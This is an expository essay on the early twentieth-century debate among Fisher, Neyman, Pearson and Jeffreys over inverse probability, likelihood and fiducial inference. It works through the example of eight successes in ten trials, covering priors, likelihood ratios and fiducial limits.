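# Fisher, Neyman and Pearson on whether likelihood or probability can measure rational belief in a hypothesis

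## Probability, likelihood and the step from sample to population

From the 1920s to the 1950s, the statisticians Ronald Fisher, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson disagreed about what a sample justifies believing about the population it came from. Fisher held that likelihood, which does not obey the laws of probability, can measure rational belief in a hypothesis where probability cannot. Neyman and Pearson denied that an investigator's confidence in a hypothesis can be reduced to a single number, and they based their tests on the frequency of wrong decisions. Both camps were reacting to an older method, inverse probability, which assigns a probability to the hypothesis itself. Fienberg (1997), in *Introduction to R.A. Fisher on inverse probability and likelihood*, describes that method as the typical way to think about statistical inference when Fisher was a student at Cambridge.

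### The three men and the main dates

Fisher (1890–1962) joined Rothamsted Experimental Station, an agricultural research centre north of London, as a statistician in 1919. He first defined likelihood in a 1921 paper on correlation (Aldrich, 1997, *R. A. Fisher and the Making of Maximum Likelihood 1912–1922*). He treated the idea more fully in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics* (1922), which he read to the Royal Society on 17 November 1921 and published the following April. That paper set out a general theory of how to draw conclusions from samples. Stigler, in *Fisher in 1921*, calls it arguably the most influential article on mathematical statistics of the twentieth century.

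Egon Pearson (1895–1980) worked at University College London in the department of his father, Karl Pearson, the dominant British statistician of the previous generation. Neyman (1894–1981) came there on a fellowship in 1925 after working as an agricultural statistician in Poland. According to Bartlett, in *Neyman and the Theory of Statistical Inference*, their collaboration grew out of a letter Pearson wrote to Neyman towards the end of 1926 about the logic of statistical tests, and Neyman later said he did not at first notice that there was a problem. Pearson supplied the questions and Neyman developed the mathematics. They published their first results in two parts in *On the Use and Interpretation of Certain Test Criteria* (1928), then gave the theory a more systematic form in *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933).

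On 18 December 1934 Fisher defended his approach at a meeting of the Royal Statistical Society. *The Logic of Inductive Inference* (Fisher, 1935) appeared in the society's journal with the discussion, to which Pearson and Neyman both contributed. Neyman said in the discussion that his system and Fisher's rested on very different foundations yet were "very close in their final results". Relations were much worse by 1955, when Fisher published an attack on the whole school that had grown up around Neyman's ideas. Pearson (1955) answered him the same year in *Statistical Concepts in Their Relation to Reality*. Neyman (1956) replied from Berkeley in *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher*, observing that Fisher had named him more often than anyone else and with "the more expressive invectives".

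### Reasoning from sample to population

A statistician who measures a hundred plants usually wants to learn about all plants of that kind grown under the same conditions. Fisher made this idea precise by treating any set of data as a random sample from a "hypothetical infinite population", meaning everything that the same causes could have produced. On this view a probability is a proportion in such a population. Saying that the probability of throwing a five is one-sixth means that exactly one-sixth of an infinite series of throws, with the die in its original condition, would be fives. It does not guarantee that proportion in any finite number of throws.

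A few numbers are usually enough to describe the population, and Fisher called them parameters. A statistic is a number that the statistician calculates from the sample. Hand (2015), in *From evidence to understanding*, illustrates the difference with a coin that may be bent. The coin's probability of landing heads is a parameter that nobody can observe directly. Anyone can calculate the proportion of heads in a run of tosses, which is a statistic and varies from one run to the next while the parameter stays the same.

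If the parameter is known, the mathematics of probability gives the chance of every possible sample. This is deduction, and no one in the dispute questioned it. Reasoning from a known sample to an unknown parameter is harder, because many different populations could have produced the same sample, some readily and some only by a rare accident. Fisher called this reasoning inductive, since it goes "from the particular to the general", and insisted that its conclusions could be uncertain and still be mathematically rigorous, provided that their uncertainty was stated exactly.

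In 1928 Neyman and Pearson wrote that an investigator can either start from a supposed population and ask how probable the sample would be, or start from the sample and ask how probable it is that it came from that population. They noted that most people preferred to start from the population, partly because they were suspicious of inverse probability. But they doubted that anyone could get very far without also arguing from the sample back to the population. They pointed out that there would be no problem to solve unless the investigator was prepared to consider that the sample might have come from a different population.

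A hypothesis is a supposition about the population, and hypotheses differ in how much they specify. Neyman and Pearson call a hypothesis simple if it determines the probability of every possible result. A composite hypothesis determines the general form of the probabilities but leaves at least one parameter open. Their example is the normal distribution, a bell-shaped curve with two parameters, the mean and the standard deviation (a measure of spread). A hypothesis that states both values is simple, while one that states the mean and allows any standard deviation is composite. Scientists often test composite hypotheses. For example, a researcher who asks whether two groups have the same average usually has no particular spread in mind.

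### Eight successes in ten trials

One small set of data can illustrate all the methods in dispute. Ten independent trials, each either a success or a failure, give eight successes and two failures. The trials might be tosses of a coin or patients receiving a treatment. The chance of success, p, is the same at every trial and is the only parameter. The two hypotheses are that p is 0.5 and that p is 0.8. Both are simple, since each determines the probability of every possible number of successes. The hypothesis that p is greater than 0.5 is composite, as Mayo (1992) notes in a similar coin-tossing example in *Did Pearson Reject the Neyman-Pearson Philosophy of Statistics?*

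Any particular order of eight successes and two failures has probability p⁸(1 − p)², because the trials are independent and their probabilities multiply. There are 45 such orders. The probability of eight successes in ten trials is therefore

45 × p⁸ × (1 − p)².

This comes to 45/1024, or 0.044, if p is 0.5, and to 0.302 if p is 0.8. The table shows these two figures with the probabilities of other results, and includes two more values of p for comparison.

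| Successes in ten trials | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 0.623 | 0.150 | 0.033 | 0.002 |
| 6 | 0.205 | 0.200 | 0.088 | 0.011 |
| 7 | 0.117 | 0.267 | 0.201 | 0.057 |
| 8 | 0.044 | 0.233 | 0.302 | 0.194 |
| 9 | 0.010 | 0.121 | 0.268 | 0.387 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.028 | 0.107 | 0.349 |

Each column gives the probability of every possible result under one hypothesis. The column adds up to one, apart from rounding, because one of those results must occur. The trials produced eight successes, so only that row describes what happened.

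The 0.044 in that row is the probability of eight successes if p is 0.5, not the probability that p is 0.5, and the two can differ greatly. No value of p fits eight successes in ten better than 0.8, yet the probability of the data in the column for 0.8 is still below one-third. With more trials it drops further, and 80 successes in 100 have a probability of about 0.1 when p is 0.8. In a large experiment, every exact result can be improbable under the true hypothesis as well as under the false ones.

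### Bayes' theorem

To get from the probability of the data to the probability of a hypothesis, something more has to go in. Bayes' theorem, which goes back to a paper by Thomas Bayes that appeared in 1763, shows what. Write H for a hypothesis and D for the data. The probability that H is true and D occurs equals the probability of H multiplied by the probability of D if H is true. It also equals the probability of D multiplied by the probability of H given D. Setting the two products equal and dividing by the probability of D gives

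P(H | D) = P(H) × P(D | H) / P(D),

where the upright stroke means "given". P(H), the prior probability, is the probability of the hypothesis before the data. P(H | D), the posterior probability, is its probability after them. The denominator P(D) is the sum of P(H) × P(D | H) over all the hypotheses under consideration, and it makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

Suppose that 0.5 and 0.8 are the only possible values of p, and that they start out equally probable. Then the posterior probability that p is 0.5 is

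(0.5 × 0.044) / (0.5 × 0.044 + 0.5 × 0.302) = 0.13,

which leaves 0.87 for the value 0.8. Now change the starting point, so that the prior odds are 9 to 1 in favour of 0.5. It helps to picture a thousand populations, 900 with a success chance of 0.5 and 100 with a success chance of 0.8, and to run ten trials on each. About 40 of the 900 will give exactly eight successes, and so will about 30 of the 100. Of the 70 or so populations that match the data, 40 have a success chance of 0.5, and the posterior probability of that value is 0.57.

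The same ten trials thus leave one person fairly sure that p is 0.8 and another slightly inclined to think it is 0.5. Neither has made a mistake in the arithmetic. The theorem has a second form that separates what the data contribute from what each person brought along:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio here is the probability of the data if p is 0.8 divided by their probability if p is 0.5, which is 0.302/0.044, or 6.9. Eight successes in ten therefore multiply a person's odds on 0.8 against 0.5 by 6.9, whatever those odds were. Someone who began at even odds ends at 6.9 to 1 for 0.8, while someone who began at 9 to 1 for 0.5 ends at about 1.3 to 1 for 0.5. Anyone who began with odds above 6.9 to 1 for 0.5 will still think 0.5 the more probable value after seeing the data.

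The dispute was about where the prior probabilities in Bayes' theorem come from, not about the theorem itself, which follows directly from the rules of probability. If a coin is drawn at random from a bag in which nine coins in ten are fair and the tenth has a 0.8 chance of heads, the prior odds that it is fair are 9 to 1, because of the mix of coins in the bag. Most scientific hypotheses are not drawn from a known population in this way, and Fisher regarded the priors that people supplied for them as arbitrary.

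### Likelihood

Fisher's alternative was to stop at the figures 0.044 and 0.302, from the table's row for eight successes, and call them likelihoods. He defined the likelihood of a parameter value as a quantity proportional to the probability of obtaining the whole set of observations if that value were the true one. Read as probabilities, the numbers apply to a possible result with the hypothesis held fixed, but read as likelihoods, they apply to hypotheses with the result held fixed. Fisher had written of "inverse probability" in his earlier work, and Edwards (1997), in *What Did Fisher Mean by “Inverse Probability” in 1912–1922?*, interprets the new word as Fisher's way of clarifying what he had meant.

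A likelihood is defined only as proportional to a probability, so it has no meaning alone and is useful only in comparison with other likelihoods. If the investigator had written down the order of the successes and failures, the factor of 45 would drop out, and the two probabilities would be about 0.00098 and 0.0067 instead of 0.044 and 0.302. Their ratio would still be 6.9, and the order of the results gives no further information about p. Fisher explained the comparison in terms of frequency. To call one value of p three times as likely as another is to say that it would yield the observed sample three times as often. In the ten trials, populations with a success chance of 0.8 would produce eight successes 6.9 times as often as populations with a success chance of 0.5.

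The value of p with the highest likelihood is the observed proportion of successes, here 0.8. Fisher called it the optimum, and choosing it as the estimate of p is his method of maximum likelihood. On these data, no value of p has a likelihood more than 6.9 times that of 0.5. For convenience, Fisher suggested setting the highest likelihood at one and measuring the others against it. On that scale 0.5 has a likelihood of 0.15, while 0.7 has 0.77 and 0.9 has 0.64.

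Figures on such a scale would look odd as a set of probabilities, since 0.77 and 0.64 alone add up to more than one. Likelihoods need not add up to any particular total. If 0.5 and 0.8 are the only possible values of p, their probabilities must sum to one, both before and after the data, but their likelihoods, 0.044 and 0.302, sum to 0.346. The four likelihoods in the table's row for eight successes sum to 0.773. Adding a column for p = 0.75, with a likelihood of 0.282, would raise the total to 1.055. The number of possible columns is unlimited, and Fisher noted that the sum over all values of p is infinite.

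The sum of two likelihoods also has no meaning. The probability that p is either 0.5 or 0.8 is the sum of the probabilities of the two values, but the likelihood of that statement is not the sum of their likelihoods, 0.044 and 0.302. That sum is 0.346, and no value of p gives eight successes a probability higher than 0.302. Being unsure which of two values is correct cannot make the data more probable than the better of them would. The probability of the data, given that p is either 0.5 or 0.8, is an average of 0.044 and 0.302 weighted by the prior probabilities of the two values, so it cannot be calculated without them. Equal weights give 0.173, and weights of 9 to 1 in favour of 0.5 give 0.070.

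Every composite hypothesis raises this difficulty. If all that is known is that p exceeds 0.5, the probability of eight successes could be anything from nearly zero, when p is very close to one, to 0.302, when p is 0.8. In the second part of *On the use and interpretation of certain test criteria*, Neyman and Pearson (1928) adopted the convention of representing the whole hypothesis by its best-fitting member, and divided that member's likelihood by the highest likelihood of any population under consideration. The ratio is then 1 for the hypothesis that p exceeds 0.5, because it includes 0.8, and 0.15 for the hypothesis that p is at most 0.5. They avoided priors this way, but judged a whole family by its most favourable case. Fisher mentioned this extension in 1934 but set it aside, and kept likelihood for hypotheses that give every parameter a definite value.

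Likelihood has one property that probability lacks, and Fisher made much of it. Nothing obliges an investigator to describe the population by p. A gambler would prefer the odds of success, p/(1 − p), which are 1 when p is 0.5 and 4 when p is 0.8. Writing w for the odds, the probability of eight successes in ten becomes

45 × w⁸ / (1 + w)¹⁰.

The likelihood is 0.044 at odds of 1 and 0.302 at odds of 4. Relabelling the populations leaves these likelihoods and their ratio unchanged, and the same population still has the highest likelihood. This is because a likelihood is the probability of the data in a particular population, which doesn't depend on how the population is labelled. Fisher made the same point with a trigonometric relabelling and reached "an exactly equivalent solution".

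A probability distribution over the possible values of p behaves differently, because it assigns probability to ranges of values, and relabelling stretches some ranges more than others. If the prior spreads probability evenly over all values of p from 0 to 1, the posterior distribution after eight successes in ten is highest at 0.8. If the same distribution is expressed in terms of the odds, it is highest at odds of 2, which correspond to a p of 0.67. The peak moves without any new information because the curve's height is probability per unit of scale, and the units have changed.

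This is also why likelihoods cannot meaningfully be integrated, which is the continuous counterpart of adding them up. The area under the likelihood curve for the ten trials is 0.09 when plotted against p and 5 when plotted against the odds. Because the area depends on the choice of scale, it cannot measure anything about the population. Fisher concluded that a single value can have a likelihood but an interval cannot. Likelihood can therefore compare p = 0.5 with p = 0.8, but it cannot by itself give the chance that p lies between 0.7 and 0.9, or that p exceeds 0.5.

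For some of Fisher's contemporaries that was a serious gap. Harold Jeffreys, the leading British defender of inverse probability, granted in his written comments on the 1934 paper that likelihood goes a long way, but held that "the theory of probability finishes the job". Looking back in 1955, Pearson attributed the controversies largely to a failure to agree on which numerical measures would most help people who have to draw conclusions from data. In the example of eight successes in ten trials, the hypothesis that p is 0.5 gives the data a probability of 0.044. Its posterior probability is 0.13 or 0.57, depending on the prior, and the likelihood ratio is 6.9 in favour of its rival. The question is which of these quantities, if any, measures how strongly to believe the hypothesis.

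## When Fisher let probability measure belief in a hypothesis

In a 1921 paper Fisher wrote that "we can know nothing of the probability of hypotheses", but when he reprinted it in 1950 he called this "hasty and erroneous". Zabell (1992), in *R. A. Fisher and the Fiducial Argument*, traces how his views changed over some thirty years. His considered objection was only to posterior probabilities that rest on an invented prior, such as the 0.13 that even prior odds gave for p = 0.5 in the ten trials. He accepted them where the prior was a known frequency. From 1930 he also believed that some data give a parameter a probability without any prior.

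### The population of populations

Fisher defined every probability as a proportion in an infinite population, and the statement that p is 0.5 does not describe such a proportion. The trials sampled a single population with a single value of p. An investigator who does not know how that population arose has no collection of populations in which to find the proportion where p is 0.5. Fisher wrote in 1922 that "we can know nothing whatever" about the frequencies of such values.

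For Fisher, a hypothesis about p could have a probability only if the population was itself drawn from a collection of populations. Fisher (1930), in *Inverse Probability*, called this collection a super-population, and in 1935 he called it a "population of populations". If an investigator knows that the population was drawn at random from a super-population in which each value of p has a known frequency, Bayes' theorem gives a posterior probability that is also a frequency. It is the proportion of populations with the stated value of p among those that would be drawn in this way and then give eight successes. Fisher accepted this as "a perfectly direct argument" and said that it was not, strictly speaking, inverse probability. Drawing a coin at random from a bag in which nine coins in ten are known to be fair meets his condition. Zabell (2022), in *Fisher, Bayes, and Predictive Inference*,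 concludes that Fisher objected to using the uniform prior to express ignorance, not to priors that summarise real knowledge.

The inverse argument proper begins when the investigator knows nothing about the super-population and therefore takes every value of the parameter to be equally probable. Fisher complained in 1922 that this derives an important piece of knowledge, the exact distribution of p, from complete ignorance. In 1935 he added that the postulate changes the kind of reasoning involved. Having assumed a super-population, the investigator argues from the general to the particular, as in any problem about dice, and so makes a deduction from an assumption instead of solving the inductive problem of learning about a population from a sample.

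Fisher thought he needed to explain why such an argument had convinced mathematicians as able as Laplace and Gauss. They knew that probability expresses some uncertain judgments exactly. Judgments about hypotheses are uncertain too, so they assumed that these must also be probabilities, and they had no other mathematics of uncertainty that might have made them doubt it. But probability can suit some uncertain inferences without suiting all of them, and Fisher was about to offer likelihood for some of the others.

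### What a uniform prior assumes

The standard choice of prior for an unknown proportion spreads probability evenly over all values of p from 0 to 1. In 1922 Fisher asked why anyone should spread it evenly over p in particular. His example was an angle θ, defined by

sin θ = 2p − 1.

As p goes from 0 to 1, the angle θ goes from −90° to 90°. A p of 0.5 corresponds to a θ of 0°, and a p of 0.8 to about 37°. θ describes the population just as well as p does, and Fisher considered it the more suitable variable for some purposes. An investigator who knows nothing about p also knows nothing about θ, and so could express the same ignorance by spreading probability evenly over θ.

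The two priors disagree. Near p = 0 and p = 1 a small change in p goes with a large change in θ, so an even spread over θ piles probability up at the extremes of p. In terms of p, its density is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)). After eight successes and two failures, the uniform prior for p gives a posterior density proportional to

p⁸ (1 − p)²,

while the uniform prior for θ gives one proportional to

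p^7.5 (1 − p)^1.5.

A curve of the form p^a (1 − p)^b is highest at a/(a + b), so the two posteriors peak at 8/10, or 0.80, and 7.5/9, or 0.83. The peaks differ because the posteriors are different distributions, both drawn on the scale of p. Redrawing a single posterior on the scale of the odds also shifts its peak, but that is a different effect.

| | Uniform prior for p | Uniform prior for θ |
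|---|---|---|
| Probability that p exceeds 0.9, before the data | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Peak of the posterior density of p, 8 successes in 10 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Posterior mean of p, 8 successes in 10 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Posterior probability that p is below 0.5, 8 successes in 10 | 0.033 | 0.026 |
| Peak of the posterior density of p, 80 successes in 100 | 0.800 | 0.803 |

Few investigators would act differently on 0.80 and 0.83. But Fisher argued that neither the data nor the investigator's ignorance was a reason to favour one column over the other, and that other scales would move the peak further. For instance, spreading probability evenly over the logarithm of the odds would put the peak at 0.875.

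Fisher had also seen a prior distort an estimate. In 1917 Karl Pearson and several colleagues criticised his work on the correlation coefficient, a measure of how closely two quantities vary together. They wrongly charged him with using a uniform prior and tried one they thought better. As Zabell recounts, Fisher complained that their method turned a sample correlation of 0.600 into an estimate of 0.462, only 0.002 above the value they had assumed most probable beforehand. He said the answer depended almost wholly on the opinions of whoever did the calculation. Their prior was not uniform, so the example extends his complaint to any prior without evidence behind it.

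The same difficulty arises when there are only a few hypotheses. With even prior odds between 0.5 and 0.8, the ten trials gave odds of 6.9 to 1 for 0.8. But someone might split the first hypothesis in two, such as a fair coin minted before 1900 and a fair coin minted later. Although the date does not affect the tosses, giving the three hypotheses equal priors halves the odds to 3.4 to 1 and raises the posterior probability that p is 0.5 from 0.13 to 0.23. Fisher made this argument in general form in 1922 and observed that no one had offered a rule for telling relevant distinctions from irrelevant ones.

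By 1930 Fisher could also explain why the arbitrary choice of prior had done so little visible harm. Gauss and others had taken a uniform prior and then reported the peak of the posterior distribution, which they called the most probable value. An investigator who does this with p gets 0.80. One who instead puts a uniform prior on the angle θ and finds the peak of θ's own posterior density gets sin θ = 0.6, which also means p is 0.80. The arbitrary choice of prior and the arbitrary choice of the peak cancel out, leaving the value with the highest likelihood, which needs no prior. Fisher argued that if the posterior distribution had been real, people would have preferred its mean or median to its peak. The means in the table do depend on the prior.

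### How old the criticism was

Fisher presented the case against inverse probability as largely settled before his time. In 1922 he credited the logicians George Boole and John Venn and the mathematician George Chrystal with "decisive criticism" of it. In his last book, *Statistical Methods and Scientific Inference* (1956), he described a growing disaffection with inverse methods during the second half of the nineteenth century. Zabell (1989), in *R. A. Fisher on the History of Inverse Probability*, went back to these three critics and other writings of the period and found that inverse methods, at least in modified form, remained theoretically respectable until the 1920s. Fisher himself, and then Neyman, put them out of favor for about a quarter of a century.

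Fisher's own testimony supports Zabell here. He had learned inverse probability at school and for some years saw no reason to doubt it. In 1922 he admitted that he had based his first account of maximum likelihood, ten years earlier, on the same principle. In 1930 he wrote that the theory had survived because until recently its critics had offered nothing to replace it, which is hard to reconcile with a decisive refutation in the previous century. The Harvard mathematician Julian Coolidge also thought the method defective, but used it "with a sigh, as the only thing available under the circumstances".

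Others were still trying to repair inverse probability. In 1920 Karl Pearson published what he took to be a proof that any continuous prior leads to the same predictions as a uniform one. The two posterior means in the table, 0.75 and 0.77, refute this, since each is also the probability of a success on the next trial. Zabell found the objection about scales in the earlier work of the German physiologist Johannes von Kries, who noted that a uniform prior for a substance's weight per unit of volume is not uniform for its volume per unit of weight. Fisher's argument was sound but not original, and it had not been enough to drive inverse probability out of use.

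### Jeffreys' reply and Fisher's answer

In his written comments on Fisher's 1934 lecture, Jeffreys said that he had read fairly widely on the subject and had never met the population of populations. He said that neither Laplace, nor later writers such as the economist John Maynard Keynes, nor he himself had used it. He considered probability a primitive idea that does not depend on a population. A person can therefore express ignorance directly, and the distribution that does so "rests on no postulate beyond the fundamental notion of probability itself". He blamed the difficulties partly on people who would not say exactly what they did not know, and partly on opponents who insisted that anyone who says "I do not know" must mean something else.

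He then argued from Bayes' theorem that likelihood needs probability to justify it. With many observations the likelihood has a sharp peak, and hypotheses far from the peak have negligible posterior probability whatever their priors. Near the peak the prior usually varies so little that it can be treated as constant. In large samples, then, the posterior probability is proportional to the likelihood, and Fisher could have reached his results more easily by stating this.

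If the sample grows from ten trials to 100, with 80 successes, the two posterior peaks are at 0.800 and 0.803. If 0.5 and 0.8 are the only possible values, the likelihood ratio in favour of 0.8 rises from 6.9 to about 230 million. Prior odds of 9 to 1 for 0.5 were enough to make 0.5 the more probable value after ten trials, but now make no practical difference.

Beyond likelihood, Jeffreys wanted the probability that the true value of a quantity lies within certain limits. The measurements may also depend on a second unknown that does not interest the investigator, such as their variance (the square of the standard deviation). With posterior probabilities, Jeffreys could fix the limits and add up the probabilities over every value of the variance to get a single figure.

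Fisher answered the historical point by quoting Bayes. In Bayes' essay, someone throws a ball onto a level table, where it is equally likely to stop in any region of the same size, and a line through its resting place divides the table in two. The person then throws a second ball several times and counts how often it stops on a given side of the line. The first throw sets the chance of success in the later throws, so Bayes had described a population of populations and a physical process that picks from it. Bayes proposed using the same prior where nothing is known only afterwards, in a separate note.

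Bayes' note contained a better argument than Fisher's summary suggests. According to Zabell, Bayes took ignorance to be about the number of successes. If p has a uniform prior, every number of successes from zero to ten in ten trials has the same probability, 1/11. A uniform prior for θ would make ten successes almost three times as probable as five. Re-expressing p as θ doesn't change the number of successes, so this is a reason to prefer the uniform prior for p. The argument still depends on the judgment that ignorance means treating all the counts as equally probable. In his 1935 comments, Jeffreys used a uniform prior for an unknown proportion without explaining why the proportion was the right scale.

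Fisher accepted that errors in the prior matter less as observations accumulate. He replied that this is no reason to think the postulate true, and that it shows instead that "it must be possible to draw valid conclusions without its aid". This is persuasive up to a point, because a conclusion that barely changes with the prior must get its content from the data. But Jeffreys' conclusion was a probability, which cannot be calculated from the data without some prior. The prior's declining influence in large samples is also no help with ten trials, and small samples interested Fisher most.

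While analysing a table of criminal convictions among twins, Jeffreys had given two unknown proportions an even chance of being exactly equal. Fisher was also scathing about this assumption, and doubted whether any living statistician would agree with it. He wrote that if prior probabilities really had this property, that alone would justify keeping them out of any argument with practical aims.

### A probability without a prior

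In the same 1934 lecture Fisher said that where probability does appear in inductive reasoning, "we shall welcome it as a familiar friend". He had in mind an argument he had published in 1930 and called fiducial. The simplest case is the mean of a normal population whose standard deviation is known. Deborah Mayo sets it out, following the statistician David Cox, in Error Statistics' *Can’t Take the Fiducial Out of Fisher* (2019).

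Suppose that the heights of a variety of plant follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean μ and a known standard deviation of 10 cm. A botanist measures 25 plants and calculates their average, M. In repeated samples M varies around μ with a standard deviation of 10/√25, or 2 cm. The quantity

Z = (M − μ) / 2

therefore has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, whatever μ is. Statisticians call such a quantity a pivot. A variable with this distribution falls below 1.645 in 95 per cent of cases, so

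P((M − μ) / 2 < 1.645) = 0.95.

Rearranging the inequality inside the brackets gives

P(μ > M − 3.29) = 0.95.

Only the order of the terms has changed. The botanist now finds that the 25 plants average 52 cm. The limit is 52 − 3.29, or 48.71 cm, and on Fisher's argument the probability that μ is below 48.71 is 5 per cent. The limits for all percentages together make up the fiducial distribution of μ, which is normal with mean 52 and standard deviation 2. The botanist can use it to find, for example, a probability of 0.68 that μ lies between 50 and 54. Jeffreys wanted statements of this kind, which likelihood cannot supply.

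Fisher's example in 1930 was the correlation coefficient. Four pairs of observations with a sample correlation of 0.99 give a lower 5 per cent limit of about 0.765 for the population correlation. The true value can be below that limit only if the sample correlation has exceeded the 95 per cent point of its distribution, which happens once in twenty trials. Fisher wrote that "in this sense" the population correlation has a probability of one in twenty of being less than 0.765.

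Much depends on those three words. Before the botanist measures anything, M is uncertain and μ is a fixed number, and the 95 per cent describes how often the limit will fall below μ. Once 52 replaces M, nothing in the statement varies. Cox reads "μ exceeds 48.71" as one member of a hypothetical long run of such statements, 95 per cent of which are true. Mayo accepts a probability for the pivot but not for μ. Fisher went further and treated the resulting probability as a measure of rational belief about μ. In a letter that Zabell quotes, he compared the case to a die, where the frequency in all future throws gives the probability for any particular throw.

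Jeffreys objected in 1935 that anyone content with a fiducial probability has mistaken it for a posterior one. The two can differ greatly in the botanist's case. Suppose this variety is a random choice from many related varieties, and records show that their mean heights follow a normal distribution around 46 cm with a standard deviation of 2 cm. Bayes' theorem then gives a probability of 0.42 that μ is below 48.71 cm, while the fiducial probability is 0.05.

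In 1930 Fisher saw no contradiction in such a result, because the two figures are frequencies in different collections. The 0.42 applies to varieties whose samples averaged exactly 52 cm. The 0.05 applies to all samples, each with a limit calculated from its own average, and it holds for any distribution of the means. He thought the fiducial statement was more general and more useful. But a botanist who has just found an average of 52 and has the records would be foolish to ignore them.

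### The conditions Fisher set

Fisher said from the start that the argument worked only if the statistic varied continuously and depended on a single unknown parameter. The two also had to rise together, so that each value of the statistic corresponded to one value of the parameter.

The ten trials fail the first condition because a number of successes is a count. If p is 0.493, eight or more successes have a probability of 5 per cent, so 0.493 is the lower limit after eight successes. But there are only eleven possible results, and therefore only eleven possible limits, so the proportion of wrong statements cannot stay at 5 per cent for every p. If p is 0.5, the limit is too high only after nine or ten successes, which happens about 1 per cent of the time. The argument shows only that the probability that p is below 0.493 is at most 0.05, and Fisher accepted in 1935 that such data yield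 an inequality.

He also found a way round the problem for one kind of experiment. Bacteriologists estimated the density of organisms in a fluid by diluting it repeatedly and noting which samples were still fertile. Fisher proposed using a random number between 0 and 1 to set the first dilution, which made the outcome continuous and restored the exact statement. Neyman, who had just shown that inequalities are otherwise almost unavoidable, praised the "remarkable device".

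A further condition was that the estimate should use all the relevant information in the sample. In 1930 Fisher mentioned only estimates found by maximum likelihood, and he later criticised himself for not explaining why. The reason became important in 1934, when Neyman presented his theory of confidence intervals as a development of Fisher's idea. These intervals are ranges calculated by a rule that captures the parameter in a stated proportion of samples. Fisher called the theory a "wide and very handsome" generalisation, but said it had sacrificed a good deal.

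Fisher worried that different pivots give different answers. When the standard deviation is unknown, an investigator can estimate it from the squares of the deviations or from their absolute sizes. Each estimate leads to a valid pivot and its own distribution for the mean. Fisher chose the estimate based on squares because, for normal data, it contains all the information in the other estimate and more. Using the absolute deviations would be like throwing away part of the data at random and reasoning as though the rest were everything. He said that statements based on such estimates were true, provided people understood that they were not the whole truth.

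In 1956 Fisher added the last condition, that nothing be known about the parameter beforehand, and admitted that he had missed it in 1930. The botanist with records of related varieties would now have to use Bayes' theorem. Fisher also gave up the idea that fiducial and posterior probabilities mean different things. Zabell found this change in his textbook *The Design of Experiments*. In editions up to 1953, Fisher wrote that the two kinds of statement differed in logical "content", but in the 1960 edition he changed the word to "basis". The shift brought him closer to Jeffreys. By one account, Fisher told Jeffreys that he agreed with him more than with Neyman's school, and Jeffreys warmly agreed.

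### Where the argument broke down

The fiducial distribution for μ looks like an ordinary probability distribution, and Fisher treated it as one. Zabell gives a simple case in which this fails. If x is a single observation from a normal population with standard deviation 1, the fiducial distribution of μ is normal around x. The usual rules of probability then give a distribution for μ², and its lower 5 per cent limit is always above zero. Even an observation of exactly 0 gives a limit of about 0.004. So if μ is 0, the claim that μ² exceeds the limit is false in every sample, when it should be false in only 5 per cent of them. The problem doesn't arise for a quantity that always rises with μ, such as its cube, because cubing the limits for μ gives the correct limits for μ³.

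Fisher's fiducial argument ran into worse difficulties in problems with several parameters. In 1935 he claimed a general method for finding a joint fiducial distribution for all the parameters. He applied it to the difference between the means of two normal populations with unknown and possibly unequal variances, which became known as the Behrens–Fisher problem. In 1936 the statistician Maurice Bartlett pointed out that Fisher's solution did not have the stated error rate in repeated samples from the same two populations.

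Fisher tried several replies over the next few years. By 1939 he was arguing that samples nobody had drawn had no bearing on what to infer from the pair in hand. That position is reasonable, and Jeffreys would have agreed with it. But in 1933 Fisher had defined fiducial probability by reference to "the population of all possible random samples". The frequency in repeated samples had made the 1930 argument convincing, and he now had nothing to replace it with. Bartlett also doubted whether the joint distribution could yield valid statements about other combinations of the parameters. He was right in general, but Fisher could dismiss him easily because his example, the sum of the mean and the standard deviation, belongs to the one family of combinations for which the method works.

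In his last attempt at a foundation, in 1956, Fisher said that a probability statement requires a reference set of cases, assurance that the present case belongs to it, and no "recognizable" subset with a different frequency. For example, the next throw of a die has a one in six chance of being a six only if nobody can identify a subset of throws that includes it and in which sixes are more common. Fisher held that no such subset could exist if the estimate used all the information and nothing was known about the parameter beforehand.

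Fisher offered no proof, and the claim was wrong in his main example, the mean of a normal population with unknown standard deviation. In 1963, the year after he died, Robert Buehler and Alan Feddersen showed that recognizable subsets exist in this case. An investigator can tell from the sample alone that it belongs to a group for which the stated probability is wrong.

Zabell calls the fiducial argument Fisher's "one great failure", though he adds that the problem it addressed is still unsolved. Fisher was less sure of the argument in private than in print, and once told the statistician Leonard Savage, "I don't understand yet what fiducial probability does." He still ranked fiducial probability above likelihood, which he placed among the "weaker levels of uncertainty" in one of his late papers. He was left with likelihood for the ten trials, because the fiducial argument gives only an inequality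 there and any prior would be invented.

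## Fisher's argument that likelihood measures rational belief

Fisher held that likelihood measures rational belief. This goes further than saying that a result is more frequent in one population than in another. Eight successes in ten trials, for example, occur 6.9 times as often when the probability of success is 0.8 as when it is 0.5, but anyone can accept this without deciding how strongly to believe in either population. Fisher asserted his view from 1922 onwards, but he argued for it at length only in his 1934 lecture to the Royal Statistical Society, where he started from what makes one estimate better than another.

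### How the claim developed

In his 1921 paper Fisher already used likelihood for more than choosing the best value. Investigators of the time reported an estimate with its probable error, a margin wide enough to contain half of all errors, and some took this to mean that the true value had an even chance of lying within the margin. As Aldrich recounts, Fisher rejected that reading. He said that when the estimate has a normal distribution with a constant spread, the margin contains the values whose likelihood is more than 0.797 of the maximum. But he had not fully adopted this way of thinking. Elsewhere in the paper he compared two hypotheses by their tail areas, the probabilities of a deviation at least as large as the observed one. Tail areas are not likelihoods, because they include the probabilities of results that did not occur. The two areas were 0.142 and 0.00014, and Fisher concluded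 that the second hypothesis was about a thousand times less likely.

Fisher connected likelihood with belief in a footnote to the 1922 paper. Keynes had recently proposed a logical kind of probability for cases that lack the frequencies mathematical probability requires. Fisher wrote that "in an important class of cases" likelihood could measure "the degree of our rational belief" in Keynes's sense. But Keynes required his quantity to add up as probabilities do, which Fisher considered somewhat arbitrary. Likelihood does not add up this way, so it fell outside Keynes's theory.

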